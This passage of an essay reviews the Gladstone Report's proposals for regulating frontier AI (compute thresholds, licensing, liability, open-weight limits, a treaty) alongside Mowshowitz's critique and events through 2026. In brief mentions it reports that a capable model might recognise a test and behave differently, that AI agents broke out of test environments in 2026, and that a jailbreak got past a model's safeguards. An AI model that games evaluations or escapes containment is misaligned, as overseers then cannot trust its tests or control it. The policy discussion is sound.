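Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, training a GPT-4 equivalent would take less than 10^25 FLOP within nine months of GPT-4's training and less than 10^24 in about three years. After little more than five years, it would take less than 10^23, a level at which the example scheme imposes no duties. To keep restricting the same capability, a regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold.

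The Gladstone report concedes, in a passage that TIME quotes, that it could "ultimately become impractical" to contain advanced AI by controlling compute. As one remedy, it says the new agency could consider blocking the publication of research that makes algorithms more efficient, but it admits that this might harm the American AI industry and prove unworkable.

Mowshowitz found three examples of worrying research in the full report: DPO, a simpler way to train a model on human preferences; AutoGPT, software that lets a language model act on its own; and FlashAttention, which speeds up a central step in the model's calculations. He understood the motive but thought the report went too far. By the survey's account, FlashAttention cuts training times by up to a factor of three. It uses chips better but doesn't reduce the number of operations, so it doesn't affect a threshold in FLOP, but it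 could shorten an 18-month breakout time to six months.

Publication controls would also have to apply to people far outside the frontier labs, and American law does not cover foreign labs. Allen raised a similar problem with banning open weights, asking whether the open-source community would move to Europe. The Chinese company DeepSeek has since published its models' weights and detailed accounts of its methods.

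Readers of the review drew opposite lessons from this. One argued that regulators almost never tighten a threshold once it exists, so they should set it far lower than today's algorithms seem to require, perhaps low enough to exclude GPT-4. This is the best defence of Gladstone's numbers, and it doesn't depend on GPT-4 being dangerous. Even so, this reader expected compute rules to gain only a few years. Another replied that a legal limit would make efficiency a major priority for researchers, which would make compute a worse measure of danger. That effect is probably real but limited, because chips are expensive and companies already have a strong reason to use fewer of them.

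### How the numbers have aged

Gladstone's example ban would have stopped most of the major models that followed. In July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which had taken 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. It estimated that Grok 4, released by Elon Musk's company xAI in July 2025, took about 5×10^26. That almost exactly matches fourfold yearly growth from GPT-4's release, so the survey's forecast of compute was good.

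Mowshowitz's numbers, by contrast, came to look too high. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. The estimate for Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, is slightly lower. Both models are stronger than the original GPT-4 and have open weights.

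| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Gladstone's example | Mowshowitz's likelier numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1×10^25 | Tier 4 | Tier 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^25 | Tier 4 | Tier 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3×10^24 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 | Tier 4 | Tier 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0×10^24 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |

Mowshowitz wanted Tier 3 to begin with models substantially stronger than GPT-4. Within a year and a half of his review, companies were publishing such models, trained with about a thirtieth of the compute needed to trigger his rule. A floor of 10^25 would also have been too high to cover them. Gladstone's floor of 10^24 would have applied if their makers had been subject to American law.

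Two figures for DeepSeek are also well below the 18-month target. The company reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 chips in about two months. That excludes the earlier research and failed experiments, so a group starting from nothing would have needed longer. IAPS (2025), a policy institute, judged that DeepSeek's models put China about six months behind the leading American systems. That lag is not quite a breakout time, because DeepSeek was not starting from scratch.

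Training compute has become a poorer guide to capability at the frontier too. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out earlier in 2025. Developers were putting more effort into reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from the results, and into letting models reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI found that progress on three of its four measures sped up around the time of these changes. Compute used to answer questions does not count towards a training threshold.

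Legislators have adopted numbers from both schemes. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, the level of Gladstone's example ban. Its guidelines treat 10^23, Gladstone's Tier 2 floor, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided it can also generate language (Clifford Chance, 2025). California and New York both chose 10^26, Mowshowitz's likelier floor for Tier 3. But all three places impose duties above their thresholds rather than a ban, so Europe's use of 10^25 does not endorse Gladstone's ban.

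The legal research institute LawAI defends compute as an imperfect but clear and measurable test, and calls updating "perhaps the most important element" of an AI policy. A threshold could also move automatically, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. By one forecast, such a rule would apply to 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. That would keep the regulator's workload steady, but as the largest training runs grew, the rule would stop covering older capabilities, whether or not they had become safe.

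Mowshowitz's proposed ban has not yet been clearly tested. If training compute grew fourfold each year from GPT-4, the largest training run would reach 10^27 FLOP around the end of 2025 and 10^28 in the second half of 2027. A more cautious projection on LessWrong is that models will reach about 900 times GPT-4's compute, or 1.9×10^28 FLOP, between 2028 and 2030.

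## The proposed licensing agency, liability rules and treaty

Someone would have to set the compute limits, check that developers kept to them, and step in when they didn't. Harris and colleagues proposed giving this work first to the executive branch, then to Congress and finally to diplomats.

### Interim rules and the AI Observatory

The AI Observatory would track frontier development, assess threats and share its findings. The interim rules for developers, called RADA ("responsible AI development and adoption") safeguards, had a precedent in the *responsible scaling policy*, in which a lab commits to particular tests and precautions as its models become more capable. Anthropic had written one, and OpenAI had something similar. The plan would make such commitments mandatory and extend them across the supply chain.

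Mowshowitz could think of only one reason to oppose the Observatory, a wish to keep officials from knowing enough to intervene. He thought other labs might voluntarily meet the standard of Anthropic and OpenAI, though Meta might have to be compelled. He found the interim rules too demanding, again because of their low thresholds.

The legal basis for the interim rules was also uncertain. The Gladstone Report named four laws that might let the president act without Congress, among them the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, but admitted that these laws might not apply. Mowshowitz notes this without discussing it further, but it was a serious weakness, because the interim rules were supposed to give Congress time to act.

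### A licence to train and deploy

Congress would then create FAISA, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with power to write rules and issue licences. TIME reports that a frontier company would need FAISA's permission to train and deploy any model above a certain level of compute. To get it, the company would have to meet requirements on how it trained, monitored and secured the model. FAISA could raise the limit on legal training runs as evidence of safety built up, or lower it if someone found dangerous abilities in existing models. The think tank CNAS (2023) had already urged Congress in July 2023 to set up a frontier AI regulator that could enforce minimum standards.

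Mowshowitz thought a sane system could hardly work any other way. He would have tidied the list of duties but found it mostly reasonable if the thresholds were right. He saw the remaining objections as objections to all *prior restraint*, meaning any rule that makes people get permission first instead of judging them by results. That is a fair description of the disagreement, but it doesn't settle who is right. The argument against judging by results is that some of them would be irreversible.

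A licence is useful only if the tests behind it are reliable. Harris and his co-authors warned that tests cannot cover everything a model can do, that a developer can manipulate them, and that a capable system might notice it was being tested and behave accordingly. Mowshowitz agreed. He wanted evaluators to be independent of the development team and to keep changing the details of their tests, and he did not want labs to control who evaluated them. Those measures would make it harder for a company to cheat, but they would do much less about a model that recognizes a test.

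### Liability and emergency powers

Developers would also owe a legal duty of care to prevent accidental harm and break-ins to other people's systems, protect their models' weights, and guard against unauthorized use. Responsibility for accidents and attacks could extend to every level of the supply chain, including companies that never trained a model.

Mowshowitz read the proposed liability rules as strict liability combined with a ban on open weights. A duty of care normally makes a developer pay for harm only if it was careless, but strict liability makes it pay even if it was careful. Developers could gain protection from strict liability by volunteering for the Tier 3 rules. Mowshowitz saw this option as a possible alternative to very low compute thresholds. A company that believed its model was harmless could skip the extra rules and pay for the harm if it was wrong.

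Liability has the advantage of using what the developer knows about its own model. But no company can pay damages larger than its assets, so liability deters least for the catastrophes the plan is meant to prevent. Mowshowitz pointed out that the Gladstone Report does not consider compulsory insurance, an idea he associates with the economist Robin Hanson. An insurer would have a reason to examine the model beforehand, though it could not cover an extinction either.

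The plan proposed criminal charges for the worst violations. Mowshowitz accepted that wilfully ignoring an order to stop should be a felony. But he wanted a narrower definition of the offence of breaching "the conditions" (presumably of a licence), because people who had done little wrong could be charged under a vague one.

The emergency powers would let the government suspend a licence, order a company to halt particular capabilities or take precautions, and in the extreme case impose a general moratorium. Companies could later sue for economic losses if the action proved unjustified. Mowshowitz wrote, "I hate the framing on this," but he wanted the government to be able to make a company stand down if its AI threatened to get out of control. The right to sue is a safeguard because it gives officials a reason to be sure of their facts.

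### The restriction on open weights

The Tier 3 rules would require developers to protect their models' weights, which would amount to a ban on open weights for those models. The Gladstone Report also says that authorities should "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail sentences for violations.

Edouard Harris told TIME that they had spent a long time looking for ways around this recommendation. One reason for it is that a developer can never take back a published model. Harris gave another in VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*. He said nobody knew how to predict how dangerous other people could make an open model by fine-tuning it (training it further). He wanted controls until somebody knew how, so that larger releases could then go ahead safely.

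Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, which is a reason to wait, since a developer who holds back can still publish later. But this is true even of a harmless model, so it doesn't tell a regulator where to draw the line. Mowshowitz would have allowed open weights in Tier 1, forbidden them in Tier 3, and drawn the line somewhere in Tier 2. He also noted that if a clearly stronger model is already open, that is some evidence that a new release will be safe.

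Greg Allen sympathized with the worry about open models but doubted that American law could reach developers who moved to Europe. The US government did not try to ban open models. In 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restricting model weights but recommended keeping the option for future models.

Allen's objection has become stronger, although China has turned out to matter more than Europe. Most open-weight models are now Chinese, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Some American agencies have blocked DeepSeek's models on government devices, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*, but that doesn't stop anyone else from using them.

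Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* also concludes from tests by Britain's AI Security Institute that how close a model is to the frontier in dangerous abilities matters more than openness alone. Restricting weights hinders weaker attackers but does little against those who can train their own model or steal one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise proposes releasing models in tiers, according to demonstrated safety and the risk of misuse.

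Releasing an open model is irreversible, as Harris says, and Allen is right about the limits of American law. A national ban can delay the spread of powerful open models only while that country's companies lead in developing them. Meta was among the leaders in early 2024, so a ban then might have caused some delay, but a ban would now need China's agreement to do so.

### The treaty, the chips and China

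The last stage would apply the same limits abroad. Harris and his colleagues hoped for a treaty that would also require cloud providers to report how their customers use computing power. The treaty would also track chips through the hardware itself, and an International AI Agency would check compliance. According to TIME, the government could grant export licences only for chips with built-in technology that reveals whether someone is using them for a large training run.

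Mowshowitz called the treaty the correct goal, provided the thresholds were right, but thought the proposed steps towards it lacked substance, asking, "So, more summits, then?" The steps included briefings for foreign leaders, a statement of the American position, and a new United Nations commission, although a UN group was already meeting.

Mowshowitz summed up the allies' joint control of the chip supply as "AI for me (and my friends) but not for thee", and asked why China would sign. If the plan needs China to join, China must gain something, and he found no discussion of what that would be. If China does not join, America must be far enough ahead not to care, which is hard to combine with strict limits on its own companies. The only way around this that he saw was to cut off China's chip supply almost completely and hope that it could not make good chips itself. This is his most damaging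 criticism of the plan, because it would apply even if the plan used thresholds he approved of.

A later proposal, Plan A, starts from this problem. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote part of the plan, explains how it would work. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them into licensed data centres that each side could inspect. The forecasters think inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the rest. The two countries would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. After 2030 they would forbid training new open-weight models.

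Under Plan A, China has reason to agree because it shares some of America's fears about AI and, being behind, would benefit from an enforced tie. A tie is a worse deal for the United States, which is ahead, and the scenario avoids this problem by assuming that American leaders make only good choices. The monitoring technology would also take another year or two to develop. Still, Plan A answers Mowshowitz's question far better than a club of allies does.

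Of Gladstone's proposals, chip controls also have the clearest counterpart in current American policy. According to the essay on chip regulation, the Trump administration introduced rules in January 2026 that make chipmakers check their customers' identities and physical security.

### What governments have done since

President Biden's AI order required developers of the largest models to report to the government but did not require them to get its permission. That reporting requirement ended when the order was revoked in January 2025.

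States then wrote their own disclosure rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. According to The Paypers, a trade publication, New York's RAISE Act will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) notes that states still disagree on definitions and scope.

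On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. FAISA would also have had the power to keep a model off the market, but European law does not make developers obtain a licence before training. The EU's AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines those incidents for "AI systems" but not for general-purpose models, which leaves the duty unclear.

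The measures closest to licensing came from the administration that had revoked Biden's order. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by May the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* described how the White House had also refused to let Anthropic offer Mythos to more companies.

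The White House issued *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before they release it to other trusted partners. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models qualify. The order is explicitly voluntary and does not authorize mandatory licensing.

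Ten days later, the Commerce Department banned foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and its general-release version, Fable 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the cause was a single *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and said it had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find. Anthropic is an interested party, but the government did not publish a fuller account with its order. The order imposed a licensing requirement that lasted 18 days. When Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, it told Anthropic by letter that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

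In return, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release. OpenAI had already limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the administration approved a wider release in July. In early August, officials reportedly finished the framework that the June order called for but would not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice. Rinehart (2026), from the other side of American politics, calls it "an ad hoc licensing regime" in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*.

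| Measure | Main effect on developers | Closest to |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Publish safety frameworks and report incidents | Disclosure |
| SB 315 | Undergo annual independent audits from 2028 | Audit |
| EU AI Act | Face evaluation, fines and possible market restrictions | Supervision after release |
| Executive Order 14409 | May offer models for early testing | Voluntary testing |
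| June 2026 export controls | Needed a licence to give foreign nationals access | Licensing |

The label fits the effect on companies, which now have good reason to wait for approval. But FAISA would have worked under a statute, with rules that applied to everyone and were known to developers before they began training. The June order also had much in common with the emergency powers Gladstone proposed, except that Gladstone's proposal included compensation.

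### Whether to regulate at all

Mowshowitz thought Harris and his co-authors made a good case against self-regulation. They had argued that labs face immediate pressure to build bigger systems and no equal pressure to make them safe. Mowshowitz added that some companies, including Meta and the French lab Mistral, had already announced what he called their intention to be irresponsible. Companies do sometimes restrain themselves, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos, but one company's restraint does not bind its rivals. After AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting and investigations.

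The Gladstone Report conceded that its rules would slow the frontier labs and argued that the slowdown was justified. Its better argument was that security rules help America compete, because a rival that steals a leading model's weights catches up. Mowshowitz accepted both points and added that China regulates its own companies heavily. The theft argument supports security rules but does not justify a slow licensing process. In 2026 RANE warned that limits on American releases could hand Chinese rivals a victory. Mowshowitz replies that pre-release tests by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, have not noticeably delayed launches. That supports testing, but the June order cut users off from two models for more than two weeks.

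Mowshowitz thought the report should also have answered the best objection, that governments regulate badly. Lobbyists and legislators rewrite careful proposals, agencies apply them in unintended ways, and bad rules are hard to remove. Large companies may also capture their regulator and use the rules against smaller competitors. He replied in 2024 that we must compare the law we would really get with doing nothing, and that doing nothing was unacceptable here. That is the right comparison, but he gave little evidence for his conclusion, so his argument will persuade only people who already think the danger is great.

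By May 2026 he had a stronger reply. He argued that governments that refuse to prepare rules still intervene when a crisis comes, and improvise something worse. Events over the next few weeks supported his argument. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that concerns raised by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, prompted the June order. If so, one executive helped take a competitor's product off the market by speaking to the White House, without having to capture a law first. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz was glad that the policy of doing nothing had ended, but called opaque, politicized decisions "maximally Not The Way".

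A sceptic could take the same events as a reason to oppose the agency, since the officials who improvised in June would have been running FAISA. Critics cited in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* fear that this administration would abuse any licensing regime. A statute with published standards and access to the courts would limit such abuse but not rule it out. Despite its experience, Anthropic wants a legal process through which the government can block unsafe models. Under OpenAI's rival proposal, the evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Both companies are helping to write rules that would bind them, so the worry about regulatory capture remains.

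The last objection was that we should wait until we know which rules work. Mowshowitz gave three replies. An existential danger might be impossible to stop by the time anyone could see it clearly. Regulators already knew where to intervene, at chips, data centres and very large training runs. If powerful models spread first, governments would later have to control every device that could run or alter them, which would be far more intrusive.

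The first reply is sound if one accepts the danger. The second was overstated, because companies soon published models stronger than GPT-4 that had taken far less compute to train. The third remains a prediction, because strong open models have spread and no such controls on ordinary devices have followed. Mowshowitz conceded in 2026 that earlier proposals had set their thresholds and timing prematurely. But with a technology that improves exponentially, he wrote, "your choices are too early or too late". That is a good reason to build the Observatory and write the emergency procedures early, since neither depends on choosing the right FLOP threshold. It is a weaker reason to ban training runs early, because a mistaken ban would do much more harm.
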